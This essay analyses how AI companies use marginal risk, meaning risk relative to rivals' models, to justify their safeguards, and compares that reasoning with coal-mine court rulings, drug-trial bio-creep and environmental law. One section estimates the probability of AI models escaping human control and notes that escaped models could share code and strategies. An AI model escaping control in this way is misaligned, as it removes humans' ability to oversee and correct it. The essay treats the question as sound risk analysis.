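The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to give some people the model and compare them with people who don't have it. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

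In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The measured marginal risk was therefore slightly negative, but the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. So few people succeeded in either group that, by a rough calculation, the true effect of AI access could be anywhere from a nine-point decrease in the completion rate to a six-point increase.

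The results for individual tasks look less reassuring. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The models available in late 2026 are also far more capable.

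This was strictly a pre-AI baseline, since the comparison group had no AI models. A similar trial with a post-AI baseline would give the comparison group the best existing models, and would usually have to be much larger. With the water pump figures, a trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 5%, and about 6,700 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 5%.

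Marginal risk is easiest to measure when the baseline is far less capable than the new model. If a company compares its model with a rival's that is almost as good, it may be unable to measure the difference any better than the absolute risk. It might then report no significant increase, though almost any small trial would give that result.

### A model trained to do its worst

Companies therefore usually compare models with one another on tests that don't involve people. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as the company could make it.

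For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models that other companies had already released.

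The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of capability in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance on them. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to it without such retraining. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

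The comparisons with o3 and with other open-weight models support that decision in different ways. OpenAI had assessed o3 against a fixed threshold, so a model weaker than o3 should also be below the threshold, whether or not other open-weight models exist. The comparison with other open-weight models uses a post-AI baseline, and gpt-oss would have passed it even if those models had been very dangerous. The case for release would have been much weaker if only this second comparison had been favourable.

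OpenAI's method was also more cautious than an ordinary comparison. It tested the new model at its most dangerous but tested rival models without retraining them. This makes the marginal risk look larger, because a criminal could retrain the rivals too. Companies that want believable comparisons could do the same.

### What companies' policies allowed in October 2025

A post-AI baseline matters most when a company uses it to decide how much protection its own model needs. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

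| Company | What it compared its model with | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival that had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might require weaker safeguards for its own models |
| OpenAI | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind could adjust its recommended security level |
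| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | The model would reach the critical threshold only if the harm could not happen without it |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Microsoft might conclude that its model had no dangerous capability |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Amazon might conclude that its model was below the threshold |

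Most of these clauses were fairly new. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's original frameworks had no such clause, and both companies added one in early 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included the comparison in their first frameworks, published in February 2025. Google DeepMind later deleted a sentence that had made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but kept the clause on security.

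Meta, Microsoft and Amazon put the comparison inside the threshold, where it is hard for outsiders to see. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, the company's own model may never count as dangerous, so the company doesn't have to announce that it has lowered anything. Amazon's wording is also ambiguous, because "existing tools" might or might not include other AI models. If Amazon set the threshold at an increase of 3 points, the new model in the water pump example would be above it when compared with internet search, but below it when compared with the competitor's model.

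OpenAI's clause was more transparent. A model kept its "High" or "Critical" rating whatever rivals did, and the comparison with rivals could change only its safeguards. To weaken them, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a model without comparable safeguards, and conclude that this change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

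Assessing a model "rigorously" is difficult, even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Judging a rival's model is harder still. Williams and colleagues point out that companies keep some safeguards secret, that public test results may not be comparable, and that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for evaluating even their own safeguards. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will conclude that it can relax its own safeguards, and competition gives it a reason to make both mistakes.

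Even if the comparison is correct, the total risk stays the same only under further conditions, for instance that criminals know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it.

These clauses could also affect compliance with the EU Code. A signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code does not clearly prevent it from basing them on the increase in risk over what rivals' models already make possible.

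### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, which also published the October survey, says that the original version specified the safeguards required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

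The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may be less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), acknowledges that earlier versions of the company's policy always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The current version makes this exception much more central. It also overstates the previous version's strictness by describing it as a commitment to reduce absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did.

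In return, Anthropic must now publish more about its reasoning. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which must cover the absolute risk remaining for each threat after its safeguards. Anthropic must acknowledge when certain models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. A reader should therefore be able to find figures for both absolute and marginal risk, or at least a judgement of each, in the same document. None of the clauses in the October survey required this on a regular schedule.

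Further rules apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The report must then cover:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected the risk assessment
- what benefits would come from keeping its models or building more advanced ones
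- what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the policy is carried out, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also explicitly approve it. This is a good rule, because managers under commercial pressure can easily accept the argument that "our rivals are worse". Its weakness is that Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role.

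Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, covers both absolute and marginal risk, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic rated the absolute risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, so it had little need to argue about rivals for that threat. Mowshowitz also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

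The benefits in the third item involve another baseline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company was founded on the idea that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. By this measure, Anthropic's marginal risk could be negative even if each of its models adds some danger, because its example might make other companies more careful. This could be true, but nobody can test it by observing a world without Anthropic. Amodei also concedes that being ahead, which gives the company more influence, accelerates the whole field.

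### Two baselines for the speed of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a baseline can matter even when no rival is involved. A company can meet the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply them by 81.

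The new speed must be at least double two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which in EIA terms is a counterfactual, and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, which is a record of the past. Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year, would now run at 4 without AI because other sources of progress are declining, and actually runs at 9. AI has more than doubled the counterfactual speed, but progress is still slower than it used to be, so the threshold is not met.

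Under the same rule, the planned road would count as harmful only if it made the air both worse than it is today and worse than it would be without the road. The road would pass, because nitrogen dioxide would be 33 micrograms with it, compared with 38 today and 30 without it. Anthropic uses this rule because its threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady or slowing rate is not a sign of that. But the rule would be a poor measure of how much AI contributes.

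In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

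### When rivals' conduct makes Anthropic stricter

This decision matters for marginal risk because the same threshold defines the "highly capable" models in the policy's appendix on competitors. The appendix contains three commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed |
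| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In all three, rivals are a reason for more protection, whereas in the clauses of 2025 they were a reason for less. The third is particularly sensible because it makes the most careful company the standard for a given safeguard. But the promises to delay apply only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors are careful. If just one competitor is about to build a highly capable model and can't show that it is safe, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other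 cases too, but has not promised to.

The November decision is based on future models, and the promise that applies to a company in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". That promise may therefore already be relevant. Whether it binds Anthropic now depends largely on what the company knows about its competitors' plans.

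## Does it count that someone else would cause the harm anyway?

A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones is using the substitution argument: the harm would happen anyway, so the company's own choice makes no difference. Mining companies and governments have long said the same about coal and oil, and several courts have examined the argument closely. For a coal mine, it goes like this:

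1. If nobody opens this mine, other mines will supply the same amount of coal.
2. If somebody opens it, those other mines will leave that amount in the ground.
3. The world will therefore burn the same amount of coal either way.
4. An authority should not count harm that would happen anyway.
5. So the authority should ignore the emissions from burning this mine's coal.

Economists can study whether other mines would replace the coal if a new mine were refused, but whether an authority should ignore harm that would happen anyway is a legal and moral question. The claim that the harm would happen anyway also requires other mines to produce less if the new mine opens, which people often forget. If they keep producing as much and sell their coal to someone else, the new mine adds to the total coal mined.

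Replacement can also be partial:

extra emissions = emissions from the project's coal × (1 − share replaced)

Here the "share replaced" is the percentage of the new coal that keeps an equal amount of other coal in the ground. There are no extra emissions if it is 100%, but at 90% a tenth of the emissions are extra, which can still be a lot for a large mine.

### Coal leases in Wyoming

The US Bureau of Land Management (BLM) planned to lease four tracts of federal land in Wyoming's Powder River Basin that contained about two billion tons of coal. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. US law required BLM to compare leasing the land with not leasing it. BLM concluded that emissions would be about the same in both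 cases, because other mines would supply the coal if it didn't issue the leases.

Judge Briscoe (2017), writing for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this conclusion in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*. BLM had no evidence that other mines could easily replace the coal at a similar price, and had itself written that the replacement coal would cost more. A government forecast that BLM relied on projected that if coal cost 52% more in 2030, the country would burn 16% less of it. BLM argued that rising demand for electricity would outweigh any effect of price, but it had never analysed this.

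The court also called the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. Judge Baldock, who declined to join the court's remarks on climate science, agreed with its economic reasoning. Even if other mines had replaced 90% of the coal, refusing the leases would have avoided about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

The court did not require BLM to use any particular economic model, and BLM could still choose the more harmful option if it disclosed rational reasons. The court ordered BLM to revise its reports but did not cancel the leases, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

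The US Supreme Court has since made such challenges harder. Its Seven County ruling of May 2025 concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reports. It held that the agency approving the railway did not have to assess the effects of the oil wells and refineries at either end, because those were separate projects. It also said that a flawed report isn't necessarily a reason to cancel an approval if the agency would have approved the project anyway.

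An agency in BLM's position could now argue that it need not study emissions from power stations at all. It would also have a better chance of successfully arguing that it would have issued the leases whatever the emissions were, a point the Tenth Circuit refused to consider because BLM had raised it too late. But BLM chose to study the emissions and gave a reason that its own sources contradicted. Deference protects an agency less when its reasoning conflicts with its sources than when it leaves a topic out. The Wyoming ruling is therefore less useful than it was for forcing an agency to examine replacement, but its criticism of BLM's reasoning still holds.

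### A coal mine in Cumbria

In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled in Finch on a plan to extract oil in Surrey for 25 years. The county council had approved the plan, under rules derived from the EIA Directive, without an assessment of the emissions from burning the oil. Both sides agreed that someone would inevitably burn it, so the majority held that the burning was an effect of the project, wherever in the world it took place. The court remarked that leaving oil in the ground in one place does not lead to an equal increase in production elsewhere, but its decision did not depend on this.

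Replacement was a central issue in the High Court case that followed in September. A minister had allowed West Cumbria Mining to dig 60 million tonnes of coking coal, which steelmakers use in blast furnaces, from a mine at Whitehaven by 2049. The company called it a "net zero mine". It planned to reduce the mine's own emissions to 1.85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and pay to offset what remained. Michael Grubb, an expert witness for the mine's opponents, estimated that burning the coal would release another 220 million tonnes.

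The company replied that British and European steelworks would buy its coal instead of dearer American coal, which would then stay in the ground. The result is very sensitive to the share replaced:

| Share of Whitehaven coal that replaces American coal | Extra emissions from burning coal |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 2.2 million tonnes |
| 90% | 22 million tonnes |
| 50% | 110 million tonnes |

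A shortfall of 1% would therefore add more emissions than the mine itself. The company later calculated that total emissions would not rise unless the shortfall exceeded about 8%, because American mines were dirtier and their coal had to travel further. Even on that figure, about 55 million tonnes of American coal would have to stay in the ground until 2049 only because Whitehaven coal was cheaper in Europe.

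Holgate (2024), the judge in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, found that the company had never shown this. Its own consultants expected Asian steelmakers to buy more of this type of American coal, so the American mines could sell it to them. The minister had not dealt with this point. Holgate also could not reconcile the minister's acceptance that there could be "a significant degree of substitution" with the conclusion that emissions would hardly change "regardless of whether there is perfect substitution or not".

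The company also argued that burning the coal could not be a significant effect if it caused no net increase in emissions, so nobody had to assess it. Holgate answered that this "proves too much", because nobody would then have to assess the replacement either, even though the argument depended on it. He treated the burning and the replacement as separate chains of cause and effect. In one, coal goes from Whitehaven to a furnace, and in the other, a lower price in Europe leads an American mine to produce less. If both are likely, the report must assess both, and a developer who relies on replacement must supply the evidence for it.

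The company had cited an Irish case about a cheese factory that would use 450 million litres of milk a year, or 4.5% of the national supply. In that case, the authority had found that farmers would produce the milk with or without the factory. Nobody had made such a finding about the American coal. So a developer can sometimes succeed by arguing that something would happen anyway, but someone must first establish that it would.

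The court quashed the permission. The government had already conceded, and only the mine's owner defended the decision, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*.

### Norwegian oil and gas

Norway is not in the EU but applies the EIA Directive through the European Economic Area (EEA). It approved three North Sea oil and gas projects without assessing the emissions from burning the fuel they would produce, about 463 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in total. A Norwegian appeal court asked the EFTA Court (2025), which interprets EEA law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, whether these emissions were effects of the projects.

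The Norwegian government objected that the net effect was hard to determine. If Norway produced less, other countries might export more, and natural gas often replaces coal, which is dirtier. The EFTA Court held that the emissions belonged in the assessment even if this was true, because the assessment concerns the project itself and not alternative projects, "whether existing or speculative". Otherwise, a developer could leave very large emissions out of the report by claiming that the net figure was small. The public could then not comment on them. A developer may still add an analysis of net effects.

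The EFTA Court's ruling is consistent with the future baseline, which requires a forecast of the environment without the project. The court compared the project with a future in which this oil and gas stays underground. It only refused to let Norway subtract the emissions that other producers might cause anyway. The distinction isn't perfect, since carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. But the Directive's rule on cumulative effects supports the court, because under that rule other projects are a reason to report more harm.

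The EFTA Court's opinion was advisory. When the case returned to the Borgarting Court of Appeal (2025), the Norwegian State started from the premise that burning the oil and gas was an effect of the projects, but argued that a temporary halt to production required a net assessment, even if the environmental report had to give the gross figure. This makes some sense, because a report should describe what a project does, while a judge asked to stop production to prevent damage needs to know how much damage a halt would prevent.

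Reporting the gross figure doesn't determine the decision either. In 2024, while the case was still in progress, the oil companies assessed the emissions from burning the fuel, and the ministry saw no reason to withdraw its approvals.

### The principle or the evidence?

The American and English judges objected mainly to the lack of evidence for complete replacement. Neither ruled out a real offset, and Holgate accepted that emissions avoided in America could in principle count against those from Whitehaven. Under the EFTA Court's stricter ruling, the report must include the gross emissions even if the claim of replacement is well supported.

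Under these rulings, an authority can still give weight to the claim that someone else would cause the harm anyway when it makes its decision. But the rulings undermine the argument that a harm needn't be reported because it would happen anyway. They don't bind AI companies, but the same reasoning would require a company to state its model's absolute risk first and then provide evidence for any claim that a rival's model would cause the same harm.

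### Would attackers use another model?

A rival's model stays on the market when a company releases its own. The number of attacks might still stay the same, if everyone who misuses the company's model would otherwise have misused the rival's. In one respect this is more plausible than other mines fully replacing one mine's coal, because a mine can produce only so much, whereas any number of people can copy an open-weight model.

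Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing the total risk of misuse. They assume that the company's model and the rival's are equally capable.

- **Attackers know about the rival's riskier model.** This is questionable, because its dangerous abilities may not be public. An attacker may also try a famous model first, even if a less famous one would be more useful.
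- **They can switch to it cheaply.** This is often true, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can require powerful computers and technical skill.
- **They gain nothing from using both models.** This is unlikely, because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each has a 10% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 2% chance without one. A rival's model is unprotected, and 70 of the 100 know about it and can use it. If the company keeps its own safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is 7 from those 70 people and 0.6 from the other 30, or 7.6 in total. If it drops them, all 100 people have a 10% chance, and the expected number rises to 10.

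The company has therefore added 2.4 successful attacks a year, even though an equally dangerous model was already available. The formula for coal gives the same result. Without the rival, dropping the safeguards would have added 8 attacks, and the rival's model replaces 70% of them, leaving 2.4. If the 70 people who can use both models also raise their chance of success to 12% by combining them, the total is 11.4 successful attacks a year.

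These numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to find the true ones. Prices and trade figures are published for coal, but there is no similar data on would-be attackers and the models they have heard of.

### Accidents and loss of control

The substitution argument is much weaker for accidents, in which a model harms people without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice, help with a suicide attempt and damage to users' mental health. Such accidents increase as more people use a risky model.

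Suppose two companies each have a chatbot with 50 million users. One company has safeguards, and its chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million each year, which harms 50 people. Its rival lacks those safeguards, and its chatbot gives such advice to one user in 100,000, which harms 500. If the first company drops its safeguards, its chatbot will also harm 500 people a year, and the total will rise from 550 to 1,000. The rival's chatbot would not have harmed the extra 450 people, because they were not using it.

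For loss of control, each additional risky model adds to the chance that something goes wrong. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that neither escapes is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. The chance that at least one escapes is therefore 1.99%, nearly double the chance with one model. With ten such models, it is about 9.6%.

The two models' chances of failing may not be independent, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same flaw could affect both. If the models always failed together, the second would add nothing to the 1% total. But Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models could exchange code and strategies, which might make them harder to control than either would be alone. A company that assumes without evidence that its model would fail only when its rival's did is making the same mistake as BLM.

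### Is it an excuse?

Some critics reject this use of marginal risk even when the risk estimates are correct. A laboratory whose poor security could start a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. People sometimes accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse, but rarely from someone who puts strangers' lives at risk.

Practice in other industries mostly supports the critics. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find similar reasoning in research on viruses, where people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly supervised, much more so than AI companies.

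The critics also object that the argument discourages cooperation. Every company can justify its own risks by pointing to the others, so none has to improve, although everyone would be safer if all of them did. Many small increases in risk can also add up to a large one.

One reply is that an extra developer may add very little risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 60% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The first to succeed determines the outcome, which has a 50% chance of being catastrophic. The risk of catastrophe is 30% with one company, 42% with two and 46.8% with all three. The third company adds only 4.8 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

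That is correct, but each of the three companies can make the same calculation about itself. Together they would accept responsibility for 14.4 points, and nobody would answer for the other 32.4. A low marginal risk can therefore mean that the situation is already very dangerous. Marginal risk can help one company decide what to do when it can't influence the others, but it is a bad way to judge what all three are doing.

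Some defenders of AI companies reply that people work there because they believe their work makes a good outcome more likely, not because of marginal risk. Amodei makes a similar argument about Anthropic. Claiming to do good is different from claiming to make no difference, and it needs separate evidence. It also doesn't explain why a company should be free to weaken a particular safeguard.

The best argument for weakening safeguards is practical. In the earlier example, suppose 98 of the 100 attackers could easily use the rival's unprotected model. The company's safeguards would then prevent only 0.16 successful attacks a year, or about one every six years. If the safeguards are expensive, the company might prevent more attacks by spending the money on helping possible victims defend themselves. Strict safeguards can also drive customers to the careless rival, although Williams and colleagues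 note that a good safety record can attract customers and staff.

This is a good reason to move money from one kind of protection to another, but a much weaker reason to spend less on protection overall, because the danger from the rival's model remains.

### Five asbestos mines

Courts have also had to decide who should pay when several companies contribute to the same harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked at five companies' asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the companies protected the worker. Each can truthfully say its precautions would have made no difference, because the worker would still have been exposed at the other four mines.

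The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If courts applied it to each company separately, all five would escape liability, even though the worker would be healthy if they had all taken precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions abandon the test in such cases and hold each company liable.

Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, for example if several models help someone make fake intimate images of the same person. They don't offer a full legal analysis, and the outcome would depend on the country and the type of harm. A company that had protected its model and then weakened the protection because of a rival might find it particularly hard to defend itself, since it could hardly claim the danger was unforeseeable.

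## Can small permitted increases add up to a large one?

If each new model may be 5% riskier than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next, the twelfth release can be 80% riskier than the original, because 1.05 to the twelfth power is 1.80. By the fifteenth, the risk can more than double. If the company instead compares every release with the original model, none can be more than 5% riskier than the original.

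The 5% figure is invented, since the Code sets no percentage. How much a percentage increase matters also depends on how common the harm already is. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

A fixed reference prevents this kind of drift, but it limits only each model's own risk. Like the two ferries, several equally safe models in use at the same time can do more harm together than one.

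### Fish stocks

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured later losses against them. The stocks were smaller by the time the next generation started work, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal. If each generation measured a 20% loss, only 41% of the original stock would be left after four generations.

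Pauly suggested using old anecdotes to correct the baseline. For example, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Nobody wanted to buy the tuna. A young scientist with only recent catch figures might never have guessed that tuna were once a nuisance there.

The fisheries scientists lacked good records of the past, but an AI company has the test results of its old models and can test those models again if it keeps them. Drift between AI models would therefore be easier to detect, as long as someone compares new models with the older ones.

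### Drugs that are each "no worse" than the last

Drug trials are more like the Code, because a formal rule allows a new product to be slightly worse than the old one. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, giving patients a placebo is generally unethical. Researchers can then run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. A small loss of effect may be acceptable if the new drug is easier to take or has fewer side effects. But if drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, a useless drug may eventually pass, a problem statisticians call "bio-creep".

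Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, used simulations to find out when it happens. Each run began with a trial of one drug against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the drug it was compared with. If it also appeared to be better than that drug, it became the comparator for the next trial. They repeated each scenario 1,000 times and counted the runs in which an ineffective drug won approval:

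| Scenario | Runs that approved an ineffective drug, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% |
| The share falls, and researchers ignore their uncertainty about the comparator | 48% |

In the first scenario, where each drug's effect stayed constant, the rate of bio-creep was usually zero or close to it. When the effect declined, larger trials reduced the worst rate only from 16.3% to 10.2%.

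The results also depended on where the new drugs came from. In one version of the declining scenario, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of runs when new drugs tended to be slightly worse than whatever the standard was at the time, and in no runs when they came from a fixed pool.

In a scenario that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined closely, the first ineffective drug typically won approval in the ninth of the eleven trials, and never before the fifth. In those runs, the original placebo trial had given an unusually high estimate of the first drug's effect, which made it easier for later drugs to pass.

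The evidence from real trials is less direct. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, took the margins from 174 non-inferiority trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials are worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed then had a 56% chance of being worse than the old one, where "worse" includes differences too small for a patient to notice. The result depends on the assumption, since the average chance rose from 36% to 68% as they raised the assumed share of worse treatments from 50% to 84%.

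Patients who don't keep to their assigned treatment make the two groups more alike, so a worse drug is more likely to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. To counter bio-creep in migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* proposes basing the margin partly on the older drug's original trials against a placebo. This is similar to comparing every AI model with the first.

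AI models probably resemble the less favourable simulations. A reference model's risk can change after its assessment, for example if users find a way around its safeguards. Developers also try to make each model more capable than the last, so small changes in capability will mostly be increases. By contrast, in the simulation that Everson-Stewart and Emerson describe in most detail, the effect of the standard drug tended to go up and down.

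### Limits that do not move

Environmental law has several protections against small harms that add up. For example, the European Union's EIA Directive requires developers to report a project's combined effects with other projects, taking account of existing environmental problems in areas of particular importance.

A developer could avoid an EIA by splitting one large project into several small ones. The Court of Justice has ruled against this more than once. In 1999 it found that Ireland had broken the rules by requiring an EIA for peat extraction only above 50 hectares, without considering the combined effect of smaller projects. No peat project in Ireland had gone through an EIA, although mechanised cutting was destroying valuable bogs. In 2004 the court ruled against Spain, which had not assessed a 13-kilometre section of the railway between Valencia and Tarragona. If short sections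 were exempt, a country could build a whole railway without an EIA.

Absolute limits work differently because they apply to the state of the environment, not to each project's contribution. EU law limits the annual average of nitrogen dioxide in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and the limit will fall to 20 in 2030. If a street has 30 micrograms and planners build four roads that each add 3, the first three raise the level to 39 and the fourth raises it to 42, which is over the present limit. The fourth road's developer may find this unfair, since each earlier road did just as much harm. The limit protects the people who live on the street, but it does not specify how developers should share the burden of meeting it.

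A limit can still fail if the authorities apply it too loosely. EU water law forbids the deterioration of rivers and sorts their ecological status into five classes, from high to bad. A river has separate ratings for elements such as fish and plants, and the worst one determines its overall class. According to *ECJ ruling clarifies “deterioration” under Water Frame-work Directive*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the German authorities that approved the deepening of the river Weser expected no deterioration because the river's overall class would not fall. On that interpretation, if a river's fish were already rated "poor", its plants could fall from "high" to "poor" without this counting as deterioration under the law. BUND, an environmental group, challenged the approval.

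The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2015 that a river deteriorates as soon as one element falls by one class, even if the overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts as deterioration.

An element can still decline within its class, but the boundary is fixed, so repeated small declines will eventually cross it. The court's rule is also strictest where the river is already in the worst condition, the opposite of how a post-AI baseline works.

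### Traffic beside Ashdown Forest

Ashdown Forest in south-east England is a protected heath whose plants are sensitive to pollution from vehicles. Under the EU's Habitats Directive, authorities had to study a plan in detail if it was likely to affect such a site significantly, alone or in combination with other plans. Under a screening test used by Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, a plan needed no detailed study if it would add fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day to a road within 200 metres of the forest.

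Wealden District Council's development plan would add 950 vehicles a day to a stretch of the A26, which runs along the edge of the forest. This was below 1,000, so the council called the effect "neutral". The inspector who examined the plan warned that there was "very little headroom" for more development. Nitrogen pollution in the middle of the forest was already well above what the habitats could withstand.

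Lewes District Council and the South Downs National Park Authority then prepared a joint plan for a nearby area, which would add 190 vehicles a day to the A26. They did no detailed study either, on Natural England's advice. Together the two plans would add 1,140 vehicles a day, and Wealden took the matter to court.

In the High Court case *Wealden v SSCLG* (2017), the government argued that the threshold was cautious enough to allow for combined effects. The experts' only reason for advising this was that, in their experience, many plans rarely affect the same place at the same time. Mr Justice Jay called this unscientific, and it was irrelevant when the figures for both plans were known. The government accepted that a single plan adding 1,050 vehicles would have needed a detailed study. Jay saw no reason to treat the same traffic differently because it came from two plans: "The cars are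 the same and the nitrogen dioxide is the same." By the government's reasoning, two plans adding 950 vehicles each would also have avoided a detailed study.

Consultants had advised that 190 extra vehicles would make no perceptible difference to air quality. Jay answered that one could divide any total into parts small enough to ignore, but he accepted that authorities can leave out very small effects. If each plan added 20 vehicles, for example, it would take 50 plans to reach the threshold, and that many plans might be very unlikely.

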